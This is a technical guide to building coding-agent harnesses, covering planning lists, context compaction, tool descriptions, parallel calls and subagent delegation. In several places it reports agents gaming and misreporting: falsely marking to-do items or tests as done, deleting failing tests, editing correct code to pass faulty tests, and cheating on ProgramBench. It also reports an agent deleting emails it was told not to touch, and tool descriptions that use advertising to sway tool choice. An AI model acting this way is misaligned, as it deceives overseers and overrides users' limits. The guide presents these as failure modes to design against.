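Under the sample rules, the model's list should have two to five items that describe outcomes. For the date library, "move the calendar package to the new library" is a suitable item, while "open dates.py" is too small and "replace the library" is too large. Exactly one item may be in progress at a time, and the model should update the list at least once every eight or so tool calls. If its understanding of the task changes, it has to revise the list before continuing. It may end its turn only when it has completed,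 cancelled or deferred every item. For an edit of about ten lines in one file, it can skip the tool.

The rule about ending the turn is probably the most useful because it exposes omissions. An agent that has forgotten the changelog must either write it or mark it as deferred. However, the model sets the statuses itself, so it may mark unfinished work as "completed".

OpenAI gives no measurements for the tool. The rules date from November 2025, and several, such as the update every eight calls, are the kind of process instruction that OpenAI has since told developers to question. A team could keep the list and the end-of-turn rule and test whether its model still needs the rest.

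### Procedures written by the developer

The largest experiment on fixed procedures is *From Plan to Action* by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of an open-source harness called SWE-agent. Its system prompt normally contains a four-phase plan for fixing a bug:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
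3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the new test and write further ones.

The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan and with six variations. They scored compliance from three ratios:

coverage = planned phases that the agent carried out / planned phases

order = largest number of phases first reached in the planned order / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / all distinct phases that appear in the plan or the run

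compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent reads dates.py, edits it and stops. It has carried out two of the four phases in the right order and nothing outside the plan, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the repository's existing tests scores (1 × 1 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.93. The extra test run is sensible but lowers its score, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as a goal in itself.

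Removing the plan lowered the success rate of every model. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much the same workflow without being told to. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. Without the plan, both tended to read some files, make an edit and stop.

An incomplete plan was worse than no plan in tests by Liu and colleagues. When they deleted only the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and solved fewer tasks than they had without a plan. The models apparently treated the shorter plan as the whole job, so they more often skipped a useful step. A team that writes "find the bug, fix it, update the changelog" may likewise discourage an agent from running tests that it would otherwise have run.

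The DeepSeek-R1 results exaggerate this effect. With the reproduction phase removed, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, many of which ended early. Adding a harmless final step, a summary of the changes, led to the same fault in 413 runs. These failures seem to come from a fragile model struggling to use the harness, so they reveal little about the plans.

A sensible instruction can also hurt performance if it comes at the wrong point in the plan. When the plan told agents to run the existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks, probably because the long test output drew its attention to the test environment. Each model also solved between 11 and 34 tasks without the plan that it failed with it. Most of these differences were random, but in the cases that persisted, the agent had usually written a faulty reproduction test and then kept trying to pass it.

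Agents sometimes departed from the plan for good reasons. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems, so its successful runs, if anything, followed the plan slightly less closely than its failed ones. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first.

All four models are older or smaller than the current frontier, and the benchmark's tasks may have been in their training data. On 31 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The pattern across the models still suggests that a procedure helps most when the model would not follow its steps unprompted, so its value tends to shrink as models improve.

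### When to give a goal and when to give steps

Current guides recommend giving the model a goal with success criteria. Anthropic says that the instruction "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan, because Claude's reasoning frequently goes beyond what a person would prescribe. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 can infer how much work a user wants, but that developers should still specify which ambiguities should lead the model to ask a question.

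For the date library, a goal might read: "No file imports the old library, all existing tests pass, and every public function returns the same values as before." This lets the agent choose the order of work and gives it three things to check.

A fixed sequence is still right when a step in the wrong place does damage or when every step must happen. Anthropic recommends numbered steps for these cases. Converting stored dates is one example:

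1. Back up the table.
2. Convert a copy.
3. Compare the copy with the original.
4. Replace the original only if they match.

An agent that improvises the order of steps could lose data. If a person has to inspect the result of a step, Anthropic suggests splitting the job into separate API calls so that the next step cannot begin without approval.

A procedure in code can also work well for ordinary bug fixing. Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, an early system that ran every task through the same stages of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. It was competitive with free-running agents on SWE-bench Lite. But such a pipeline cannot adapt to a task that doesn't fit its stages.

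### Overplanning and reasoning effort

An agent can also plan too much. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 may overplan when a task is ambiguous, and that at higher effort it can gather more context than routine work needs. Anthropic suggests an instruction that begins "When you have enough information to act, act." The instruction also tells the model not to reopen decisions the user has made, and to recommend one option instead of surveying them all.

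The instruction doesn't apply to the model's private thinking, so it mainly targets visible deliberation. To reduce the thinking itself, developers should change the effort setting. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Prompts have more influence on some other Claude models, and Anthropic offers one for them that limits thinking to problems where it will meaningfully improve the answer.

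If an agent makes careless decisions, raising the effort level is a more direct remedy than adding "think harder" or a scripted list of considerations to the prompt. The developer should first check that thinking is on, because on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is off unless the request turns it on. No list of planning steps fully replaces thinking.

Anthropic advises lowering the effort setting on Claude Fable 5 when a task succeeds but takes too long. Claude Fable 5.1 at medium effort roughly matches the results of Claude Fable 5 for less money, so a team that keeps its old setting may pay for thinking it does not need.

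### Keeping the state of the work in files

A job of several hours should also have a record of progress outside the conversation. Anthropic recommends using the first context window to set up tests and scripts, and later windows to work through a to-do list. It also suggests keeping a different kind of record for each kind of information.

| Record | What it holds | Why this form |
|---|---|---|
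| tests.json | The name and status of each test: passing, failing or not started | A fixed structure makes it clear what to fill in |
| progress.txt | What the agent did, what comes next, and warnings | Free text can hold context that fits no field |
| Git history | Each change, with a message | The agent can see what changed and restore an earlier version |
| init.sh | Commands that start servers and run tests | A new session does not have to work out the setup again |

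For the date library, progress.txt might contain: "Calendar package finished. The reports package still imports the old library because its Excel export needs a custom format. Do that next." This note records why the agent left one package until last, which a list of changed files would not show.

Status files can go wrong in the same way as to-do lists. The agent may mark a test as passing without running it, or delete a failing test to make the list look better. Anthropic suggests telling the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. It also suggests having each new session run a basic integration test before adding anything, which checks the notes against the actual program.

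Notes can also carry lessons from one job to the next. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests storing one lesson per file with a one-line summary at the top, and recording both corrections and approaches that worked. The model should update an existing note instead of creating a duplicate, and delete notes that turn out to be wrong. It should not save anything the repository already records.

Newer models may need fewer such aids within a session. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says the model applies a user's context and preferences across tasks that take days, while earlier models may have lost track and needed reminding. But no model can use information that the harness has removed from its prompt.

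### What compaction keeps and what it loses

Most harnesses compact a long conversation by asking the model to summarise its work. They then start a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The new context may not include the exact words of the user's messages.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text in a different voice. It can change what seems settled, what seems important and how much caution seems necessary. For example, "The user may want to keep the old format" can become "Keep the old format". The agent also has little reason to look for missing information unless the harness tells it that something is missing. Pi, a small open-source harness, opens each new context with a sentence saying that it has compacted the earlier history into a summary.

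In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects long tasks in OpenCode by starting it at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. They varied more for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

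No method beat an ordinary summary by the same model, and some did worse. When the harness deleted the model's reasoning before the summary, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models' scores stayed about the same. Having Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's. Saving the full conversation to a file did not improve results. The PaperBench results cover three papers with two runs each, so small differences mean little.

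Summarisation affected the rules much more than the scores. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The first user message forbids them to copy the program, use the internet or submit anything but an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarisation prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The loss grows because each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores an omitted rule.

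GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this gap may arise because the GPT models compacted more often and so produced more late summaries. Salle and colleagues also found that cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause the cheating. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to write it down.

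The problem is milder in real coding sessions. In 44 sessions from Claude Code users, the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover many of the requirements from the half-finished code, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the archive" that way.

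### A constraint lost in a summary

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent does after losing such a rule. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

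The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so restating a rule helps a lot but does not guarantee compliance.

The same thing could happen with the date library. The user starts by writing, "Replace the old date library. Leave the archive table alone until I've checked the backup." Hours later, the harness compacts the conversation. The table shows two possible summaries.

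| | Summary that loses the rule | Summary that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Replace the old date library everywhere | Replace the old date library everywhere |
| Done | Calendar and reports packages | Calendar and reports packages |
| Rules in force | | "Leave the archive table alone until I've checked the backup." The user has not yet confirmed the backup. |
| Next | Convert the archive table, update the changelog | Update the changelog, then ask whether the backup is ready |

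Every line of the first summary is accurate, but an agent that reads it will convert the archive table next, because nothing in its prompt suggests it should wait. The second summary keeps the user's exact words and the status of the condition. Without the status, the agent might assume the user had already checked the backup.

A developer could ask for this with the following text, which needs testing: "Under 'Rules in force', copy word for word every instruction the user gave about how to work, what to leave alone and what needs approval. Note whether each condition has been met. Carry the list forward in every later summary, and remove a rule only if the user has withdrawn it."

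Anthropic's own summarisation instruction for Claude Fable 5.1 is broader. It asks the model to preserve:

- problems and how it handled them;
- approaches it tried or set aside, and why;
- requests, decisions and constraints, "stated exactly";
- the current state of the work;
- anything still open or promised;
- details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names, numbers and links.

It also tells the model to stay close to the user's own words and to shorten its own explanations much more. This is sensible because the model can often work out its reasoning again but cannot recover a user's decision. Anthropic's server-side compaction already includes such instructions, so only developers who write their own summarisation step need to add them. Anthropic gives no figures for how well the instructions work.

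Instructing the summariser to preserve constraints may not be enough. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that targeted constraints, but on stitched-together chat conversations the summaries still kept fewer than 40% of them. A separate list of constraints retained over 90% in all three settings. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, built the list by copying any constraint from each user message as it arrived, and the harness attached the list to every summary. With the list, agents chose the compliant answer to a two-option question 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone.

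The ordinary summaries in that study kept only 17% of constraints on average, compared with 81% in real Claude Code sessions. The study mostly used smaller open-weight models and inserted constraints into long conversations on other subjects, where a rule is easy to overlook. Rules in real sessions usually concern the work at hand, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to current coding products, although losing about a fifth of a user's constraints is still a serious fault.

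The way a user words a rule has some effect on whether it survives summarisation. In tool-use conversations, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention rate from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarisation prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. A user can protect the rule better by putting it in the system prompt or in a file that the agent rereads, but only permissions can enforce it.

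### Compacting later or starting afresh

Anthropic advises developers to experiment with later compaction on Claude Fable 5.1, because rereading cached text is cheap. At $0.25 per million tokens, rereading a history of 400,000 tokens costs 10 cents per call. Compacting at 100,000 tokens would save 7.5 cents per call but discard details much sooner.

Later compaction also means fewer summaries. In the OpenCode experiments, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at a threshold of 160,000 tokens, and at most twice on average at 380,000. But each summary is more reliable when the conversation is short. Wang and colleagues found retention of about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one setting, falling steeply towards 100,000. A rule still has to survive every summary, and with an independent 90% chance each time, it would more likely than not be gone after ten. Neither study measured which threshold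 best balances fewer summaries against more reliable ones over a whole session.

Another option is to clear the context and start again from the files. Anthropic says its latest models are extremely good at working out a project's state from the file system, and it sometimes recommends a fresh start over compaction. The opening prompt should be specific, for example "Review progress.txt, tests.json, and the git logs." A fresh start avoids summaries of summaries and suits jobs whose state is mostly in the code.

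Clearing the context removes any rule that exists only in the conversation. To keep those rules, the agent or the user has to copy them into a file first, and the opening prompt of the new context has to name that file. Compaction is safer when the user has been changing direction and explaining preferences, because much of that is never saved to a file.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave Codex a new way to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills, so it no longer relies on summaries alone. The experiments above used earlier models and other harnesses, so their loss rates may not apply to the new method.

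### Reminders during the work

A rule can lose influence even while it remains in the prompt. McMillan found that compliance declined during a session. Repeating the rule can help. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard four-phase plan in the prompt every five steps, and success rates rose for all four models. Measured compliance improved clearly only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped partly by returning the agents to the main task after a detour.

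How the harness inserts a reminder matters on Claude Fable 5.1. Adding a reminder to the history and later deleting it invalidates the prompt cache from that point on, and the API may reject the request or drop the model's earlier thinking. Anthropic offers a message type that avoids this:

1. After each batch of tool results, the harness appends a system message with the reminder and marks it to expire at the next user message, a category that includes the next batch of tool results.
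2. The model reads the reminder and acts.
3. The harness sends the next results and appends a new copy of the reminder.
4. The API hides the old copy from the model, although it stays in the stored history. The old copy costs no input tokens.

The prompt therefore always contains exactly one copy of the reminder, close to the end. The feature is in beta. Without it, a developer can put the reminder after the tool results in the same message. Anthropic's example is a reminder to batch tool calls, but the method works for any short instruction.

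A reminder should be brief and current. For the date library, it could read: "Do not touch the archive table until the user confirms the backup. Current item: reports package." If the harness builds this text from the list of rules and the to-do list each time, the ban drops out as soon as the user lifts it. A fixed reminder would still include the ban after the user had asked for the table to be converted.

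## Tool calls and delegation to subagents

In recent experiments on coding tasks, changing an agent's tools affected its cost and consistency more than its success rate. Advice on when to call a tool or hand work to a subagent depends on the model, because some current models do so too rarely and others too often.

### Tool definitions are prompt text

A tool definition has a name, a description and a list of parameters, each with a type. The model chooses a tool by comparing these definitions with the task, and it usually cannot see the code behind the tool. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted about 8,700 tokens in the definitions of Claude Code's 18 tools and 4,100 in its system prompt.

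A well-designed parameter can replace an instruction, as in the status field of Claude Code's to-do tool. If that field accepted any text, the model might write "done" in one item and "finished" in the next, and the developer would have to add a rule or examples. The table shows this case and two others, the second of which is invented for the leap-year repository.

| Requirement | As an instruction | As a parameter |
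|---|---|---|
| Use consistent status words | "Mark each item as pending, in progress or completed" | `status`: `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed` |
| Avoid the slow test suite | "Run only the calendar tests unless the user asks for all of them" | `scope`: `calendar` (default) or `full` |
| Work on one item at a time | "Keep one item in progress" | None, because the field describes a single item |

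If the harness rejects any other value, the first rule no longer depends on the model following it. The third rule still needs a written instruction, and Anthropic kept one.

Tool descriptions matter most when they contain something the model could not guess. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool described as "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of a work. When the description required the full title, the agent supplied the title of Newton's *Principia*.

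Guo and colleagues trained a model to rewrite tool descriptions and tested it on unfamiliar tools, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. On requests that needed several steps, success rose from 33.5% with the original descriptions to 44.6%. A simpler rewrite, made by prompting a model with general documentation guidelines, reached 41.5%, so most of the gain came from ordinary good documentation. The test supplied the correct result after every step, even if the agent had chosen the wrong tool, so it provides little evidence about how errors build up. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, since on another benchmark the rewritten descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by at most 1.4 points.

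A team can get these gains with a simple process. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft chat agent that routes requests to nine skills. They gave a language model each skill's description, along with requests that the agent had wrongly sent to the skill or failed to send to it. After one rewrite, routing scored 79.2% on F1, a measure that combines both kinds of error, compared with 79.4% for descriptions tuned by hand. In the one case they timed, manual tuning took 120 minutes, while an automatic process longer than the single rewrite took 3.8 minutes.

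They also tested tools from a public collection of about 16,000. Rewriting the descriptions raised F1 by less than one point when the agent chose from a short fixed list, but by about 4.5 points when a search first had to find candidate tools. Descriptions may therefore matter more in harnesses that load tool definitions only when the agent searches for them. No rewrite helped when two skills really did the same job.

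A description can also make models choose a tool more often without making the tool more useful. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compared tools that were identical except for a sentence in one description calling that tool the most effective function for the purpose. GPT-4.1 used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. A team that connects outside tools should therefore check their descriptions for advertising as well as errors. Many of these tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found thousands of MCP descriptions that gave incorrect parameter meanings or didn't explain what the tool returns.

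### How many tools an agent needs

The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined offer from one tool to more than 109. OpenAI recommends exposing only the tools relevant to the task. This saves tokens, but may not improve results much. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 of 25 tasks with all its tools and 9 of 25 without two irrelevant ones. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) added unrelated tools until there were 128, and accuracy fell by an average of only 2.3 points across 14 models. That test had just 31 requests per condition.

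A shell may be enough for many coding tasks. Park and colleagues ran 100 coding and terminal tasks in Claude Code, Codex and a bare harness with no system prompt and little besides a shell. Accuracy was similar, but Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as the bare harness. The extra text in those products also serves purposes that the tasks did not test, such as presenting results clearly to users.

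In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference on simulated office work between a shell and typed tools, which each perform one defined operation. The table gives their results for 174 tasks in a simulated software company.

| Tools available | Claude Opus 4.8: score (%) | Tokens per task | Cost | GPT-5.5: score (%) | Tokens per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
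| Typed tools, called directly | 44.9 | 945,000 | $1.20 | 45.3 | 465,000 | $0.66 |
| Typed tools, called from a program | 52.9 | 406,000 | $0.64 | 45.1 | 242,000 | $0.54 |
| Typed tools and a shell | 67.2 | 569,000 | $0.55 | 66.3 | 508,000 | $0.60 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 264,000 | $0.37 | 67.1 | 377,000 | $0.56 |

The researchers wrote the 60 typed tools themselves, so a better set might have narrowed the gap with the shell. On a second benchmark that came with its own tools, the shell's advantage was only 5 to 7 points. Adding typed tools to the shell did not detectably improve scores on either benchmark.

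Small, structured tools can make an agent more consistent. *The Devil Is in the Interface* compared a plain shell with a shell plus simple tools for searching, viewing and editing. Success rates were similar, but adding the tools raised the estimated probability of solving a task in all of nine attempts from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because the agents issued fewer malformed commands and made fewer broken edits. The tools also raised costs for the two stronger models, which made several calls for work they would have combined into one shell command.

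### Too few calls and too many

An agent underuses a tool when it guesses at something it could have looked up, and overuses one when it makes calls that cannot affect its next decision. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 is more likely than Claude Fable 5 to answer from memory instead of searching. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected turns or adding an instruction to look up unfamiliar names and names from fields that change quickly. The suggested instruction includes the words "familiarity is not a reason to skip the search", which is useful if, for example, a date library changed last month and the model remembers the old version.

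The same sentence could make GPT-5 worse, since Cursor found that the model already tended to search for things it knew. If a model searches in only 60% of the cases that need it, an instruction to search more can correct many omissions. If it already searches in 98% of them, few omissions are left to correct, so most of the additional searches will be unnecessary. A test of such an instruction therefore needs both tasks that require a search and tasks that don't.

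Limits on searching work best with a clear way to stop. In one of its prompts for GPT-5, OpenAI told the model to stop gathering context once it could name the exact content to change. If the evidence conflicted, the model could run one more batch of searches and then had to proceed. OpenAI also set a stricter limit of two tool calls, but let the model answer "even if it might not be fully correct" and ask the user for more time. Without that permission, a model that reaches the limit has to choose between stopping and getting the answer right.

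Unlike a fixed number of tool calls, a stopping condition adapts to the size of the task. Two calls are enough to read dates.py and its test but not to replace the date library across a repository. A fixed budget is better used to cap cost, and the harness can enforce it.

Some apparent underuse of tools is a technical fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that, with thinking turned off, the model occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never runs. Telling the model to use tools more often would not address the cause. Anthropic recommends keeping thinking on and lowering the effort level to control cost.

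### What sequential calls cost

Two calls are independent if neither needs the other's result and neither changes what the other reads or writes. An agent can read dates.py, its test and the changelog at the same time. It cannot usefully run the test alongside the edit meant to make the test pass, and two simultaneous edits to the same file may overwrite each other.

If the agent requests independent calls one at a time, the model has to process the whole conversation again after each result. Let *C* be the number of tokens in the conversation, *k* the number of calls and *r* the length of each result. Ignoring the short text of the requests themselves, the extra tokens compared with a single batch are:

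extra tokens = (*k* − 1) × *C* + *r* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

When a model is 100,000 tokens into a conversation and needs five files of 2,000 tokens each, requesting them one at a time instead of together makes it reread an extra 420,000 tokens. This costs about 10 cents at Claude Fable 5.1's price for cached text, and the four extra round trips also take time. In the real sessions that Park and colleagues analysed, rereading made up as much as 73% of the total cost in the longest conversations.

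*E-Bench* (2026) found that models making at least four tool calls per round used an average of 0.44 million tokens per task. Grok 4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro, which made about two calls per round, averaged 1.18 million. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how many tokens batching tool calls would save on its own.

Park and colleagues tested a batching instruction by itself on GPT-6 Luna. The average number of steps fell from 32 to 26, but the cost rose by 2%. Luna made 11% more tool calls, sometimes adding unnecessary ones to fill a batch despite an instruction not to. The additional results cost more than the agent saved by rereading less.

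Prices help explain this. On Claude Fable 5.1, new input costs 40 times as much as cached input. Avoiding one round trip in a 100,000-token conversation saves about 2.5 cents, but reading one unnecessary 2,000-token file costs at least 2 cents. The conversations in Luna's tests were much shorter, so each avoided round trip saved less. A team should therefore track total cost and the number of calls as well as the number of rounds.

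### Where the batching reminder goes

Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes tool calls in parallel when a request names several things to fetch. When the task only implies what the agent needs next, as it often does in coding and computer-use loops, the model may make one call at a time. Anthropic says this does not affect the quality of the answer, but it adds cost and delay.

Its remedy is a one-sentence instruction that begins "First privately list what you need next" and then tells the model to "request every item that doesn't depend on another's result in this one response". Making the list first makes the implied needs explicit, and the model already handles explicit needs well.

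The harness adds the sentence after each set of tool results, as the last thing the model reads before its next decision. In the leap-year example:

1. The user asks for the fix, and the model requests dates.py.
2. The harness adds the contents of dates.py to the conversation, followed by the reminder.
3. The model requests the test file, the changelog and a search for code that calls the function, all in one response.
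4. The harness adds the three results together, followed by a fresh copy of the reminder.

If the harness sends the reminder as one of Anthropic's expiring system messages, the model sees only the newest copy.

*W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, also supports placing instructions late in the context. It found that a user message before each model call controlled the number of parallel calls more reliably than a line in the system prompt. The message required an exact number of calls, which would be a poor rule for coding because the number of independent calls varies from step to step. *ParaAgent* (2026) found that a small model making parallel calls without regard to dependencies did no better than one making calls in sequence.

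The best position for batching instructions may also depend on the model. Park and colleagues tried adding suggestions after each tool call about what to batch, and found this unreliable on smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna. A plain instruction in the user's prompt worked better.

### Letting the model write a program

With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the program's output returns to the conversation. If the agent needs to know which of 60 files use the old date library, a program can search them all and return the names of the eight that do. If the model instead read each file with a direct call, the contents of all 60 would enter the prompt and stay there.

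OpenAI recommends this for work that code can do without fresh judgment at each step, such as filtering, joining or counting. Having many calls to make is not enough reason to use it. The table shows how this advice applies to the date-library job.

| Work | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List every use of the old library | Program | Large intermediate results, small final result |
| Read dates.py | Direct call | One call is enough |
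| Find out why a test fails | Direct calls | Each result may change the next decision |
| Convert the stored dates | Direct call | The action needs approval |
| Use a tool that does not document its output | Direct call | The model has to see the result before it can write code to handle it |

According to OpenAI, a general instruction to use programmatic calling efficiently does not reliably lead the model to the right choice. The prompt should specify which stage uses a program, which tools the program may call, what it must return, and when it should retry or stop. Developers should also check the final message separately, because the model can leave a file out of its report even when the program has found all eight.

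In the office experiment by Mak and colleagues, calling typed tools from a program used 48–57% fewer tokens than calling them directly, but only one of the two models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored higher. On the second benchmark, both models scored slightly lower. Giving the model a shell worked better than either method, probably because a shell also lets it combine many operations and process the results with ordinary code. Programmatic calling is therefore most useful where a company has to limit the agent to approved tools rather than allow arbitrary commands.

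Older models may be unable to write the programs reliably. Patel and colleagues compared the two methods on 309 requests from a standard function-calling benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72.2% with direct calls to 82.8% with programs, but GPT-4o's fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because its programs contained faulty line breaks. The tools only returned the arguments they received, so the scores measure how well models write calls, but not how well they use the results.

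The case for programs is clearer with very large batches. When a task required 100 parallel calls, Claude Sonnet 5 always made all of them through a program but never managed it with direct calls. It had no trouble with up to 70 direct calls, which is more than most coding steps need, and GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 directly.

### Carrying reasoning from one call to the next

A reasoning model may work out a plan before its first tool call. If the harness does not send that reasoning back with the tool's result, the model has to reconstruct the plan. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to the Responses API and returned the earlier reasoning with each request.

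In newer measurements, the effect of keeping earlier reasoning varies widely between models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping it improved results, especially on deep search and software engineering. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on tool-use tasks with several user requests. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions, the results and the current turn's reasoning.

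| Model | Success with earlier reasoning (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Model size did not predict the effect of removing earlier reasoning, and a model could make more tool calls even when its success rate stayed the same. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded either way but made 6 calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it.

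Results disagree even for the same model. Li and colleagues found that whether Qwen3-8B's reasoning was kept had no clear effect on its success rate, whereas *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it helped by about 3–5% on tasks from the same benchmark family. Removing reasoning can also help. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports an 80-task test in which removing all earlier reasoning cut input by 63.6%, and the agent's average score rose from about 0.63 to 0.72.

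The sensible default is to return reasoning in the form the provider recommends and delete it only after testing the particular model. GPT-5.6 can use reasoning from all earlier turns by default, but OpenAI advises limiting it to the current turn when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. Teams that use a service to switch between providers should check whether it removes the reasoning, since Li and colleagues describe such removal as common practice.

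### Why models need opposite advice on delegation

A subagent is a separate model instance that works on part of the task in its own context and returns a result. It can save time by working in parallel with the main agent, and its searches and the contents of the files it reads stay out of the main conversation. But its work costs money, and it may know only what the main agent tells it. For the date library, the main agent's instructions to the subagent should therefore include the user's ban on touching the archive table, even if the subagent's job is only to convert the reports package.

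Current models differ in how readily they delegate, so the developers' sample texts push in opposite directions.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed tendency | May delegate less than the developer wants | Delegates more readily than earlier Claude models |
| Suggested rule | Delegate parallel work whenever it "could save time or improve quality" | Delegate "only for large tasks that are genuinely independent and parallelizable" |
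| Further guidance | Applies to subagents as well as the main agent | Do not delegate work that takes a handful of calls; use one subagent if one is enough |

OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures for either text. Using Astra's text with Opus 5 would encourage delegation, which the model already does too much, and Anthropic warns that delegating small tasks multiplies their cost and time. The number of subagents can grow quickly when they also delegate. If every agent starts three others, three levels of delegation produce 39 subagents. Claude Code therefore has settings to limit the depth of delegation and the number of subagents running at once, and Anthropic's Agent SDK can limit spending.

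Park and colleagues' analysis suggests that delegation is worthwhile mainly on long jobs. Using finished runs, they had a language model judge which earlier steps each part of a task depended on, then calculated the cost if each part had received only those steps. Costs would have fallen by 2% in conversations under 25,000 tokens and by 30% in those over 100,000. No agent delegated anything, so the estimate leaves out the cost of writing instructions for subagents and reading their reports.

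*The Devil Is in the Interface* directly tests one kind of delegation. The main agent could describe the code it wanted in ordinary language, and a subagent running the same model searched the repository for it. With this option, agents found over 11% more of the relevant files but also read more irrelevant ones, and they solved about the same share of tasks. The estimated probability of solving a task in all nine attempts rose from 25.2% to 29.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell from 26.6% to 23.5% for Kimi K2.5.

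The main agent does not have to wait while a subagent works. Anthropic found that letting Claude Fable 5.1 keep working reduced average completion time on coding tasks, with similar quality, token use and cost. To allow this, the tool that starts a subagent should return immediately, and the harness should deliver the result in a later message. A second tool lets the main agent wait when it has nothing else to do. Anthropic says the model still often waits, so the time savings come only from the runs when it keeps working. GPT-6 has a similar option, asynchronous tool calling, which lets the model keep working while any slow tool runs, such as a 25-minute test suite.

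## Tests, self-checking and reports of completion

When an agent can run a test or another check, a failure gives it a reason to keep working instead of ending its turn. Some current models run such checks without being reminded, and a few test more than a small change requires. A passing check can mislead, because many models will change correct code to satisfy a faulty test.

### What a check does

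In its best practices guide for Claude Code, Anthropic says that Claude stops when the work looks done, so without a check, the user has to find every mistake. The check can be anything that returns a result Claude can read, such as a test suite, a build, a script that compares output with a saved example, or a screenshot to compare with a design.

A useful verification instruction specifies what to run, what to compare the result with and what to do if it fails. For the leap-year bug, it might ask the agent to:

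1. Run the calendar tests after the last edit.
2. Compare the function's results with the leap-year rule in its docstring, as well as with the tests.
3. Fix the code and rerun the tests if the code is at fault. If the cause is a missing package or a wrong test, report it.

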